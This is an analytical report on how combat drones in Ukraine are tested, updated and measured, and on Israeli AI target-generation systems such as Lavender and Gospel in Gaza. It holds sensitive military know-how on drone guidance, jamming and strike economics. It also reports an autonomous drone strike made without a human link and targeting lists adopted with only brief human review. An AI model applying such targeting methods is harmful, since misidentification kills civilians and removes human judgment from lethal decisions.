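Brave1 organizes part of the update cycle. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *Ukraine Building Drone Industry Under Fire*, a Brave1 representative said that it identifies needs with the military, supports developers with grants and expert advice, and then has their products tested quickly in combat. Brave1 gave out 750 grants, worth about $86 million, in its first two years. Its Test in Ukraine program also lets foreign companies try their equipment with front-line units.

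Individual units also run trials. Captain Markiian Yatsyniak of the 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment told Euromaidan Press that the regiment gives a promising product at least four or five months to show results and drops it if it fails. In the workshop that Schwennesen and colleagues visited, technicians test each assembled drone before anyone adds the explosives. This test is useful for checking assembly but can't show how the drone behaves under jamming.

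Units can choose their own equipment on Brave1 Market, an online shop that opened in 2025. They earn points by submitting verified video of strikes on Russian targets and spend the points on more drones. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency, NACP, says the Defense Ministry now spends most of its drone money on systems with proven combat performance. Both arrangements favor drones that work. But the points reward crews for recording hits and give them no reason to record misses, so a drone that succeeds one time in three may look as good as one that succeeds every time if crews fly it three times as often.

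Buchatskiy and Honcharuk say that some companies advertise a drone as tested in Ukraine after flying it once in a field near Lviv, hundreds of kilometers from the front.

In this system, no tester independent of the maker has to examine a drone before the first crew uses it. According to Schwennesen and colleagues, units often use systems before formal reviews are complete, or after modifying them in ways no reviewer has seen. Nobody has to test whether the drone works alongside Ukraine's other equipment either. Mykyta Puz, a technology liaison with the Azov Corps, recalled a company that offered a fast interceptor with a large wingspan. On radar it would have looked like a Shahed, and Ukrainian air defenses would have shot it down. Puz spotted the problem in the sales pitch, but a less experienced buyer might not have.

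The maker is legally responsible for a faulty drone, but the crew flying it is in the most danger. Each side hunts the other's drone pilots, so a crew that has to relaunch after a failure may be exposed for longer. Schwennesen and colleagues conclude that speed shifts risk from the developer to the operator.

### Training on combat footage

Target-recognition software is hard to train on test ranges because it needs far more examples than anyone can stage. SkyFall flies the P1-SUN against replica targets, but told DroneXL (2026) that it could never fly enough replicas to train the system. It trained the system on 10,000 combat videos instead.

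The state offers companies a much larger collection. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes Avengers Labs, a platform with 5 million frames of battlefield video in which people or software have marked targets such as tanks, artillery, infantry and Shaheds. Most of the video comes from DELTA, the software that Ukrainian forces use to follow the battle, and the ministry keeps adding more. Companies must have no Russian owners and meet other conditions in a March 2026 resolution. Mukhina's (2026) *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* reports that up to 12 British firms may also train models there, without taking the data out of the system.

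A second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, focuses on aerial targets. More than 100 companies use it and can train and check models there, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

This footage includes real weather, camouflage and the poor picture of a cheap camera, so it solves part of the problem Browne and Bailey described, in which a model works in clear weather but fails in fog. Engineers can also test every new version of a model on the same footage to see whether it has become worse at something, and can repeat more situations in an afternoon than any physical test range could.

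The ministry says that a system trained on the Avengers data detects 70% of enemy targets in real time. It doesn't give the number of false alarms, which matters more for civilians. A system could detect 70% of targets and mistake either 20 or 2,000 civilian cars for military vehicles. The 70% is also presumably a share of the targets that someone eventually identified, so it would leave out any vehicle that neither the software nor a person noticed.

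Recorded footage can show whether software recognizes a tank, but not whether the drone then hits it in wind and under jamming. It also shows the battlefield only as it was when filmed. If Russian crews start covering their vehicles differently, a model may do well on older footage and badly at the front until enough new video reaches the platform.

The Defense Ministry wants computer vision on every front-line drone as quickly as possible. Soldiers who spoke to Euromaidan Press in May 2026 accepted that this software helps drones navigate and lock onto targets, but thought its makers exaggerated. Yatsyniak called advertisements for fully autonomous drones a lie, because human operators still make the final decisions.

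### Slower changes and larger numbers in Russia

Schwennesen and colleagues contrast Ukraine's frequent small changes with Russia's practice of changing slowly and then producing in bulk. Their main example is a radio protocol called Kuznechik. Aleksandr Barashkov, a Russian developer, had seen the need for encrypted drone radios by 2023, before Ukraine used them on a large scale. According to Barashkov, the military's purchasing officials at first derided Kuznechik. Russian units kept flying mass-produced drones with poorly configured civilian radios, which Ukrainian jammers exploited. The protocol later did well in the Kursk campaign.

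Ukrainian technicians put electronics in the hollow core of a fiber-optic spool, while Russian technicians fill it with explosives, even though the surrounding cable dampens the blast. A Ukrainian engineer explained the Russian choice by saying that the Russians would just send ten more drones.

These accounts come mostly from Ukrainian engineers, captured equipment and intercepted messages. Captured drones show what Russia has already fielded, often some time after its engineers have moved on. Other observers are less dismissive of Russian adaptation. A member of the brigade lab that The Philadelphia Inquirer visited in 2025 said the Russians learn fast. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) concluded that changes in Russian drones and tactics were giving Russia important advantages and helping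 it advance on key towns.

Slower development can bring a larger benefit if the result reaches more crews. Suppose an improvement will be useful for the next 26 weeks. If an army gets it to a tenth of its crews after 2 weeks, the benefit equals 2.4 weeks of use by every crew. If the army gets it to all its crews after 20 weeks, the benefit is 6 weeks. Ukraine's shortfall is probably in spreading good solutions from the best brigades to the rest. Several of the veterans who spoke to Euromaidan Press wanted less novelty and more standard equipment that companies can produce in quantity.

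### Survival as a reason to field early

Ukrainians who defend early use argue that waiting also kills people. "Whoever is faster is more likely to stay alive," Berlinska told the Kyiv forum. When a brigade is short of artillery shells, the alternative to an unreliable drone may be nothing, or sending a soldier across open ground. CSET's attendee thought that Ukraine had few other options on its budget and that cheap drones were worth their known losses.

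The law of war requires an attacker to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and Schwennesen and colleagues point out that what is feasible depends on circumstances. A country fighting for its existence can do less testing than one buying weapons in peacetime. They add that other countries should not copy Ukraine's tolerance for risk.

UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* retells a drone engineer's account of a strike near Bakhmut about two years earlier. According to the engineer, ten drones flew without any link to a human operator and were programmed to attack whatever they detected. The crew learned only by flying in other drones afterward that the ten had hit a truck and a couple of Russian soldiers. The engineer's account is the only evidence for the strike. If it is true, the crew could not have stopped an attack on a civilian nearby.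 Ministry rules now forbid fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target.

Early use also creates problems for the army itself. Andrei Kushniarou, a battalion commander, told Euromaidan Press that some units have 20 or 25 types of ground robot and that none of them work out of the box. Having so many types makes it hard to learn from experience. In the earlier example of reliability growth, a design failed on about one in 40 sorties after 10,000 sorties. If a force spreads those 10,000 sorties evenly over 25 designs, each gets only 400 and still fails on about one in 8. Variety has some value because units can compare designs and Russian jammers have to cover more frequencies. But soldiers said that many new FPV drones do much the same thing as existing ones and have their own faults.

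Quality also varies between batches of the same product. Puz said units cannot rely on receiving consistent equipment. Around 2024, operators told Schwennesen and colleagues that 3D-printed parts often failed. Makers used these parts when they could not import the originals. The supply has since improved. A simple inspection on delivery could have caught some of the faulty parts before a crew depended on them.

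The most serious objection is that many failures are recorded incorrectly or not at all. At the 2023 conference, participants said that even inexperienced pilots blamed Russian jamming whenever they lost a drone. They also named other causes, such as pilot error, exploding batteries and automatic manufacturer updates that could make a drone unusable. One speaker estimated that friendly fire had caused half of the early losses. Manufacturers who hear only about jamming will improve the radio without fixing other faults, such as those in the battery.

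By 2026, Kushniarou said, well-known formations such as Azov and Khartia had nearly solved this problem by setting up analytical centers, but many brigades had none. Schwennesen and colleagues likewise found that reviews after missions had not kept up with the pace of change. The need to survive justifies using a drone before anyone has fully tested it, but not skipping the few minutes it takes a crew to write down why it failed. Such records would also reveal mistakes that crews could correct without new technology. Kushniarou knew of crews, for example, that had sent their supply robots along the same route for half a year.

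## Measured combat performance of drones in Ukraine

If fast correction works, drones in Ukraine should hit their targets more often as the war goes on, or at least keep hitting them as Russian defenses improve. The best test would follow one unit for several years, with the same kind of drone and the same definition of a hit. The published figures come from different units and months and are based on different definitions of success.

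### How often FPV drones hit

The most detailed count comes from Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who spent six months in 2024 and 2025 as a volunteer on an FPV team in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) counts a sortie as a success only if the drone reached the right target and its warhead exploded there. By that standard, 43% of the team's sorties succeeded. The team also turned down missions because of weather, technical problems or jamming. If those count as failures, the success rate drops to 20–30%, which implies that the team declined between 30% and just over 50% of requests.

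The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense research institute, estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* that 60–80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets in 2024, depending on the sector and the pilot's skill. Most of the drones that struck an armored vehicle did not destroy it.

In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an interview-based paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, front-line operators say that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed only 10–15% of the time, and that even very skilled pilots reach only 30–50%. Viktor Zubenko, who heads the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Technohawk, gave The Moscow Times (2025) a much higher figure, saying that Ukrainian drones hit their targets 80% of the time and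 Russian ones only 25%.

| Source | Period | Whose drones | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | About 2024 | Most FPV missions | Not defined | 10–15% |
| CSIS | About 2024 | Highly skilled pilots | Not defined | 30–50% |
| RUSI | 2024 | Ukrainian FPV drones in general | Reaching the target | 20–40% |
| Jajcay | 2024–25 | One team, sorties flown | Right target hit, warhead exploded | 43% |
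| Jajcay | 2024–25 | The same team, missions requested | The same | 20–30% |
| The Moscow Times | July 2025 | Ukrainian drones, according to a maker | Hitting the target | 80% |

Zubenko sells drones and did not report a sample, so the 80% figure deserves little weight. The other figures are fairly consistent with each other if Jajcay's team was better than average. However, Jajcay does not give the number of sorties. If there were 100, the 43% figure would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

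Hits often had limited value because most of the team's sorties went against targets that a mortar or a bomb-dropping drone had already struck. Fewer than one sortie in ten delivered a precise strike that no other weapon could have made. Jajcay thought commanders used FPV drones partly because the drones were available and they did not have to pay for them.

### Why the other sorties failed

Enemy jamming brought down 31% of the team's sorties. Ukrainian jammers that came on without warning accounted for about 3%, and interference from other drones on the same frequency for at least another 3%. In about 10% of sorties, the drone reached its target but the warhead did not explode. Since 43% succeeded, roughly 10% failed for other reasons, including dead batteries, signals lost behind hills, and pilots flying into trees or power lines. Jajcay gives no separate figure for pilot error. The share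 for jamming may be too high, since participants at the 2023 conference in Poland had noticed that pilots blamed jamming for losses that had other causes.

Technical faults were more common than this breakdown suggests. About a quarter of the drones could not take off, usually because of a bad radio receiver or video transmitter. Crews found most of these faults while preparing for launch, so the count of failed sorties excludes them. Without repairs, 100 delivered drones would produce 75 flights and about 32 hits. A software update sometimes fixed the fault, but often the crew could only strip the drone for parts. Factory inspections could have caught many of these faults without slowing the design of new versions.

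The count of failed sorties also mostly leaves out weather, because crews do not launch in heavy rain or fog. Even a drone that hit its target on every sortie could therefore leave a position undefended in fog. Few of the drones had night vision, and in winter it is dark for 14 hours a day. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) describes Russian assault groups that wait for bad weather before advancing on buggies and motorbikes. The Institute for the Study of War reported that 30 to 40 Russian soldiers could infiltrate the city of Pokrovsk in rain or fog, compared with at most 10 in fair weather.

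### The case for terminal guidance

Terminal guidance deals with the largest cause of failure in Jajcay's count. The pilot flies the drone until the target is visible, confirms it and flips a switch, and the software tracks it in the camera picture. Some of the software can lock on from a kilometer away, well outside the circle of 200 to 300 meters that portable Russian jammers typically protect. The software also helps against moving vehicles, which are hard to hit when the video arrives late.

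CSIS says that autonomous navigation, its broader term for this software, makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, raising the success rate from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. That multiple fits only a starting rate near 20%, since a rise from 10% to 70–80% would be seven- to eightfold. A skilled pilot who already hits 40% of the time would only about double that rate.

The evidence for these rates is that several people from different military organizations and companies agreed they were correct. CSIS gives no number of flights, and some of the companies it interviewed sell guidance software. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of that year's total of nearly 2 million drones. The first users may well have been good crews who chose suitable targets. The definition of success was also fairly loose, because the software could be expected to hit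 a tank somewhere but not at its weakest point.

Jajcay's figures allow a rough check of the 70–80% success rate. About 53% of the team's drones reached their targets, and about four in five of those exploded. If terminal guidance had saved every drone lost to enemy jamming, 84% would have arrived and about 68% would have hit and exploded. If it had also prevented every other failure in flight, about 81% would have hit and exploded. The team could therefore have reached 70–80% only with nearly perfect guidance, unless "success" included hits in which the warhead failed to explode. Guidance would not have helped the quarter of drones that could not take off.

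Later reports from the front are more cautious. In May 2026, soldiers accused the software's makers of exaggeration, which casts doubt on the advertising, but they gave no hit rates, so their comments don't show how much the software improves results.

Military purchases provide indirect evidence of how well terminal guidance works. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fiber-optic drones made up 70% of those Ukraine's National Guard used in September 2026, up from about a fifth. In 2025 such a drone cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one, according to Jajcay, while CSIS describes a terminal guidance module that costs $50 to $100. If the module reliably produced hit rates of 70–80%, it would be a much cheaper way to counter jamming.

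But cables have other advantages. The pilot keeps a clear picture until impact and can search inside a building, which a radio drone can seldom do. However, according to The Kyiv Independent, the heavy spool requires a larger drone that is slower, less maneuverable and easier to shoot down. The National Guard's choice suggests that terminal guidance had not solved jamming well enough to make cables unnecessary, but it does not prove that the software works badly.

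### Drones and money per hit

A cheap module may be worth fielding even if its makers exaggerate its performance. On average, a crew needs 1/p drones for each hit, where p is the success rate. The example below assumes that a drone costs $500, the figure Jajcay gives for a sortie, that a guidance module adds $100, and that video confirms four hits out of five. Its success rates are the midpoints of the CSIS ranges.

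| | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 15% | 75% |
| Drones per hit | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| Cost per hit | $3,333 | $800 |
| Drones per confirmed hit | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Cost per confirmed hit | $4,167 | $1,000 |
| Drones for a 95% chance of at least one hit | 19 | 3 |

CSIS similarly says that guidance cuts the number of drones per target from eight or nine to one or two. The last row assumes the attempts are independent, but a jammer that brings down the first drone will probably bring down the second, so a crew without guidance might need many more than 19.

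The $100 module pays for itself if it raises the success rate from 15% to just over 18%. For a team that already hits 43% of the time, the rate must rise to about 52%. Both targets are well below the advertised 75%, so an army can reasonably issue such a module before it knows the true rate, provided that the module's mistakes waste only drones. A module that locks onto the wrong vehicle after losing its radio link could kill civilians, and the table does not account for that risk.

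A mortar shell costs less than $100, so at Jajcay's rate of 43%, one drone hit costs about as much as 12 shells. A mortar that needs fewer than 12 shells per hit is cheaper. Mortars can also fire at night and in fog. However, Ukraine has often been short of ammunition, and shells do not follow moving vehicles. Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that units choosing between FPV drones and more elaborate attack drones should also consider supply and how they expect to fight.

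### Western drones at the front

Several Western companies sent Ukraine drones built or tested for much easier conditions. The American company Skydio told CSIS that it had designed its X2 reconnaissance drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan faced little or no jamming. The X2 used fixed radio frequencies. In Ukraine in 2022, Russian jamming cut its range and broke its communications, and the drone got a bad reputation among Ukrainian troops.

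Skydio says it warned that this would happen. Its staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned to develop the X10D, which can resist jamming and navigate without GPS. The company has shipped about 1,000 drones to Ukraine. More testing against the original requirements would not have revealed the X2's weakness, because the requirements were out of date.

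Another American company, Anduril, makes the Altius attack drone. Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Ukraine's security service stopped using the drone in 2024 because it lost communications and missed targets. One Altius also fell 2.4 kilometers to the ground during a test at a US Air Force base in Florida.

Anduril says that jamming had cut the hit rates of many drones in Ukraine to 10–15%, that its engineers worked there on updates, and that the Altius hit many Russian targets (Defence Industry Europe, *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*). DroneXL (2025) reports that Anduril called the failures isolated examples and cited more than 2,000 hours of tests and deployments, but gave no success rate. Those hours don't measure how often the drones hit their targets, so they don't address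 the reported failures.

The HX-2, an AI-guided attack drone made by the German company Helsing, has the most complete public record. According to a confidential briefing described in Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine*, the HX-2 achieved its intended effect in only 5 of 14 front-line deployments. The video link was unstable and the camera had no zoom, so operators had to fly the drones dangerously close to targets to identify them, and lost more drones as a result. Militarnyi's *WELT* adds that operators struggled with rigid touch controls and that Russian air defenses were not the main reason for the misses.

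Only 25% of HX-2s took off successfully in tests with Ukraine's 14th Brigade, and the launch catapult had mechanical faults, according to a German Defense Ministry presentation from November 2025 described in BB.lv's *Ukraine Suspends Orders for German HX-2 Drones After Frontline Issues* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The Defense Post's *Ukraine, Germany Pause Further Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Technical Issues* says that some of the drones lacked the parts for AI terminal guidance and navigation. If so, troops received some drones without the feature meant to protect them from jamming.

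Helsing disputes much of this. It told Kyiv Post that it did not know of the presentation, and it rejected the claim that many drones had failed on takeoff. A spokeswoman for the German ministry said its leaders had neither reviewed nor approved the document. The company and defense officials say the 5-out-of-14 figure came from an earlier configuration. Chomsky reports in *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders* that, according to the company, Ukraine was buying more HX-2s after successful tests at the front.

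Results from trials outside Ukraine were much better. Jalopnik's *Peter Thiel-Funded War Drone Demonstration Goes Up In Flames (Literally)* reports the targets hit in British and German trials. DroneXL (2026) covers the results of German army tests in December 2025, and Army Recognition covers those of an exercise in which American soldiers used the HX-2 under jamming.

| Date | Place | HX-2 result |
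|---|---|---|
| Reported October 2025 | British and German trials | 5 and 17 targets hit |
| By November 2025 | Tests with Ukraine's 14th Brigade | 25% took off |
| December 2025 | German army training center | Hit probability above 90% |
| Reported early 2026 | Ukrainian front | 5 of 14 |
| 2026 | Exercise in Lithuania | 15 of 17 |

With only 14 deployments, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere between 13% and 65%. But a drone that hit 70% of the time would have less than a 1% chance of doing as badly as 5 hits in 14, so chance does not explain the gap between the front and the German tests. Helsing improved the drone, the tests were easier, or both, and the public figures are not enough to tell how much each contributed. The 14th Brigade could find out by flying the current version and counting every attempted launch, including drones that never leave the catapult.

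Reported results for the Virtus, made by Helsing's German rival Stark, changed even faster. The drone missed in all four of its strike attempts in British and German trials reported in October 2025, but in December the head of the German armed forces said it hit more than 90% of the time. Four misses alone are weak evidence, since a drone that hits half the time would miss every shot in one of every 16 four-shot trials. A drone that hits 90% of the time would do so only once in 10,000, so either Stark fixed a serious fault within weeks or the second test was much easier. The German parliament's budget committee approved purchases from both companies in February 2026. According to Defence24, the planned contracts included strict performance targets and a limited first order, which gives Germany some protection if the drones perform worse in combat than in tests.

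Haste can explain missing parts and a faulty catapult, but the X2's fixed frequencies came from an old requirement. Ordinary soldiers could have found the HX-2's camera and control problems in a realistic trial before it was deployed. A slow peacetime program can therefore also produce an immature system if its testers do not reproduce frontline conditions.

Some companies do try to reproduce combat conditions in testing. In 2024 the American firm Shield AI flew its V-BAT reconnaissance drone at a test range in Ukraine with seven powerful jammers running at once. The drone then flew 95 kilometers into contested territory and found a Russian air defense battery, which Ukrainian forces struck with rockets. Ukraine ordered more than 200 drones from the company. The range test included jamming, which had defeated the X2, but one successful mission with company engineers on hand does not establish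 a success rate.

### What the points system records

Ukraine's government has access to far more strike data than any visiting researcher could collect. Much of it comes from video that units submit for points under the Army of Drones Bonus program, also called ePoints. The program is linked to Mission Control, an app in which drone crews log their missions. Video can show what a drone hit, and a complete log would show how many drones the crews launched. With both, analysts could calculate the hit rates by drone type, sector and month that they would need to test the update cycle.

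Publicly available results are less informative. Molloy cites program data that ranked the Vampire, a heavy bomber drone, as the most effective strike system of 2025. The Vampire is reusable, while most FPV drones destroy themselves, so a Vampire can accumulate many confirmed hits even if many of its bombs miss. A ranking by hits also captures little of the Vampire's other jobs, such as laying mines. Russian soldiers may take another route to avoid a mine, in which case there is no hit to film.

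Requiring video confirmation can make recorded hits rise even when actual hits do not. A radio-controlled drone often loses its signal near the ground, so its crew may need a second drone to see whether it hit, but a drone on a cable sends video until impact. Suppose 1,000 sorties produce 300 hits with either type. If video confirms 200 of the hits by radio-controlled drones and 280 of those by cable drones, a program that switches to cables will record a 40% increase with no change in actual hits. The National Guard's move to cables could have raised its recorded hits in this way.

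Because only hits earn points, crews have little reason to document misses and lost drones. Points can also affect which targets they choose. A crew that looks for easy vehicles to film may record more hits than one that guards a trench all night, even if the second crew helps the infantry more.

Civilian harm is the largest gap in the data. A crew earns nothing for a video of a strike on a civilian car and may face punishment for it, and the officials who check videos see only what crews send. If a pilot mistakes a farmer's van for a military vehicle, a reviewer watching the same footage may make the same mistake and confirm the hit. The program may eventually provide accurate hit rates for drones, but it cannot provide a reliable rate of wrongful strikes without evidence from people on the ground.

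### Hit rates when the enemy adapts

Molloy credits small drones with 60–70% of Russian equipment losses and about 80% of battlefield casualties. The damage that drones do has grown enormously, but so has production, from about 5,000 drones made by Ukrainian companies in 2022 to 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. With 900 times as many drones, total damage would have increased greatly even if each one had become much less likely to hit.

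The hit rate could also stay flat even if correction was working. In 2023 most FPV drones used two main frequency bands, near 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they were using frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and Molloy found that neither side had enough jammers along the front to cover the whole range. If the drones had stayed on the two old bands, their hit rate would probably have collapsed, judging by what happened to the X2. Some of the updates therefore prevent a decline, and a simple comparison of hit rates between years would not show that benefit.

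Fiber-optic drones, the best answer to jamming, also took longer to field than software fixes. One of Molloy's interviewees said their company had built one in 2022, but 500 meters of cable then cost $1,000. Large-scale production of the cable began only in 2024 and 2025, so crews who could report a jamming problem the same day might still wait two years for an affordable solution.

Long-range attack drones show that performance can also get worse. Euromaidan Press (2025) relays a RUSI finding that less than 10% of the munitions in Ukraine's deep strikes had reached a target. Against well-defended sites, about 10 drones got through from a salvo of 100 to 150. At $20,000 to $80,000 per drone, each one that arrived cost between $200,000 and $1.2 million, and its warhead was often too small to do lasting damage. In June 2026, Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving*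 reported that the success rate of the FP-1, one of Ukraine's main long-range drones, might be recovering after a "long and steep decline". Better Russian defenses could have caused such a decline even if the drone had developed no new faults.

Even so, Ukrainian strikes between January and May 2026 hit at least 15 Russian refineries and left nearly 40% of the country's primary refining capacity out of operation. Launches of long-range drones rose from 110 in January 2024 to 7,000 in March 2026, according to Molloy. If only one drone in ten got through, 7,000 launches would still put 700 on their targets.

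## Testimony and official statements on target review in Gaza

Unlike a drone pilot in Ukraine, who can usually see whether the drone reached its target, an Israeli intelligence officer who approves an airstrike on a house in Gaza may never learn who was inside. Most of the public evidence on how officers review such targets comes from Israeli soldiers and officials who spoke to journalists anonymously, and from the military's replies.

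Most of the testimony comes from four investigations. +972 Magazine, a left-leaning Israeli magazine, published two of them with its sister publication, Local Call. The first, *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023), draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. The second, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), relies on six intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets.

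The New York Times and The Washington Post each published an investigation in December 2024. The Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped select or vet targets, according to AAP's *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*. Ynet's *'Man replaced by machine'* reports that the Post interviewed more than a dozen people and obtained internal documents.

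### What the systems do

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other places to attack, including private homes where suspected militants live. Its algorithms search satellite images, intercepted communications and social networks for signs of military activity, such as a slight change between images of farmland where Hamas has buried a rocket launcher. A former military leader said the software cut a week of such work to 30 minutes, according to The Jerusalem Post.

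Lavender scores almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. Its developers gave it data on known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group, and it bases each score on how closely the person resembles those members. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant raises the score, and so does frequently changing phones or addresses.

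Where's Daddy? tracks people already on a list and alerts an officer when one of them enters the family home. It provides no evidence that the person is a militant, so it cannot detect Lavender's mistakes.

### From data to strike

As Abraham's sources describe it, a suspected junior militant became a target in the first weeks of the war through these steps:

1. Lavender analyzed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and scored them.
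2. Officers chose a threshold, and everyone who scored above it became a suspected militant.
3. An officer checked that the suspect was a man, for example by listening to the person's voice.
4. Officers entered the name into a tracking program such as Where's Daddy? and waited for an alert.
5. Officers compared an automated estimate of the number of civilians in the house with the limit in force at the time.
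6. The air force bombed the house, usually with an unguided bomb, because officers did not want to spend expensive ones on junior militants.

Errors at different steps add up. On several occasions, the suspect was not in the house when the bomb hit, because officers had not checked the location in real time. If the software picks a real militant 90% of the time and the person is at home in 80% of strikes, only 72% of the strikes will hit a militant. (The 80% is only an illustration, since nobody has published the real figure.)

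Officers took more care with senior commanders. One source thought it worth an intelligence officer's time to verify a commander but not a junior militant.

### What changed after October 7, 2023

Before the war, analysts had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it, three people told the Post. The military allowed attacks on people in their homes only if they were senior militants. Accounts of the prewar limits on civilian deaths vary. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the military, told the Post that in 2014 it accepted one civilian death for each senior militant. The Times reported that officers could risk up to five civilian deaths, and on rare occasions ten.

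On October 7, Hamas-led gunmen killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took about 250 hostage. The Israeli military immediately let mid-ranking officers order strikes that risked up to 20 civilian deaths, even when the target was an ordinary militant at home with relatives. A senior officer told the Times that the leadership believed Israel faced an existential threat, according to The Jerusalem Post.

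The military also dropped its daily limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could put at risk. One hundred strikes could then endanger 2,000 civilians in a day without breaking the rules. According to Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, the Times illustrated the effect of the looser rules with the group's count of 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people.

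Two of Abraham's sources likewise recalled limits of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. One officer said that the limit fell to five after the first week and then rose again. The military accepted more than 100 civilians for a few senior commanders. According to the Times, the military halved the limit for low-level targets from November 2023, but the rules remained far looser than before the war.

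Officers initially used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of its names and judged that it was right about the person's affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the evidence behind each name.

The army did test Lavender, but it checked for affiliation with Hamas, which is a looser standard than membership in its armed wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, including its police. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers said the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry and civil defense workers. Including them would make the software more likely to flag other civilians who communicate in similar ways.

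War also changed the data that Lavender relied on. A colonel in Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, said in a 2023 lecture that the army had first used such software in May 2021. A person who often changed phones or addresses may have stood out then. By late 2023, 1.7 million people in Gaza had left their homes, and many were losing their phones or lending them to relatives. Ordinary families now behaved in ways that had previously raised a person's score. The developers may have adjusted for this, but no public evidence shows that they did. Similarly, the Patriot failed in 1991 because the US Army used a working system in conditions its designers had not expected.

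### How many officers support each claim

The best-known claims about Lavender come from different numbers of witnesses:

| Claim in Abraham's report | Officers who made it |
|---|---|
| Lavender listed as many as 37,000 people | Four |
| The army used only unguided bombs against junior suspects | Three |
| The limit was 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior suspect | Two, who gave different numbers |
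| Review took about 20 seconds per target | One |

The 20-second figure comes from one senior officer, whom Abraham calls B. It has often been repeated as if several officers had given it, including in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*. Abraham attributes the practice of checking only the suspect's sex to "sources", without saying how many.

B. is a fairly credible witness because the officer described personal experience, had little to gain by admitting to it, and defended the statistical approach, saying it had "proven itself". But one officer's routine does not establish the average for the whole army.

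The Times investigation independently supports the claims about civilian deaths. According to The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7*, the investigation confirms and deepens earlier reporting by +972 Magazine and others. The Times also found that the pace of strikes made it hard to confirm that targets were legitimate.

### The Israeli military's reply

In April 2024 the Israel Defense Forces sent a detailed reply to The Guardian, which had also received the Lavender testimony. The IDF denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants eligible for attack. It described its information systems as tools for analysts and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets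 the definitions in international law and further restrictions set by the IDF.

The IDF also said in its reply that officers must weigh the expected military advantage against the expected civilian harm for each target separately, and that the military does not strike when the harm would be excessive. It said commanders base this judgment on the information they have before a strike, not on the results. It called unguided bombs standard weapons that trained pilots can drop precisely, and said that a clear majority of its munitions were guided.

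The Israeli military accused Hamas of placing fighters and weapons in homes, hospitals and schools and using civilians as human shields. It said it thoroughly investigates exceptional incidents, and it rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

Other official statements are mostly similar. The IDF told +972 Magazine that its AI consists of "auxiliary tools" that help officers establish whether someone is a legitimate target. IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani publicly defended Lavender in similar terms, UPI (2024) reported. The IDF also told the Post that such tools had reduced civilian harm and made the process more accurate. It acknowledged to the Times that it had changed its rules of engagement after October 7 but said its methods had always been lawful.

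### Where the accounts conflict

The clearest contradiction is over whether the military uses software to predict who is a militant. In the 2023 lecture, the colonel from Unit 8200 described software that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants and ranks the results. In its reply, the IDF denied using a system that tries to predict whether a person is a militant. The colonel's software fits that description, even though the colonel said people made the final decisions. Both statements could be true if the army had stopped using such software by April 2024, but the IDF did not say that it had.

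The accounts of human review may differ because the IDF is describing what its directives require and the officers are describing what they did. A directive can require analysts to examine every target independently while officers in an operations room approve a target after checking only that the voice is a man's. An official could then truthfully report that a human had approved every strike.

The Post's sources said that analysts vetted the Gospel's recommendations before a senior officer added them to the list of approved targets. Abraham's sources described a shorter process for junior suspects identified by Lavender early in the war. The Israeli army could well have used both processes.

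The accounts of proportionality, the duty to avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain, are harder to reconcile. The IDF says that officers assess each target separately. Abraham's sources say that a fixed number of permitted civilian deaths applied to every junior suspect. Both could be right if the number was only an upper limit and officers still weighed each strike below it, but the sources say that officers did not weigh individual cases.

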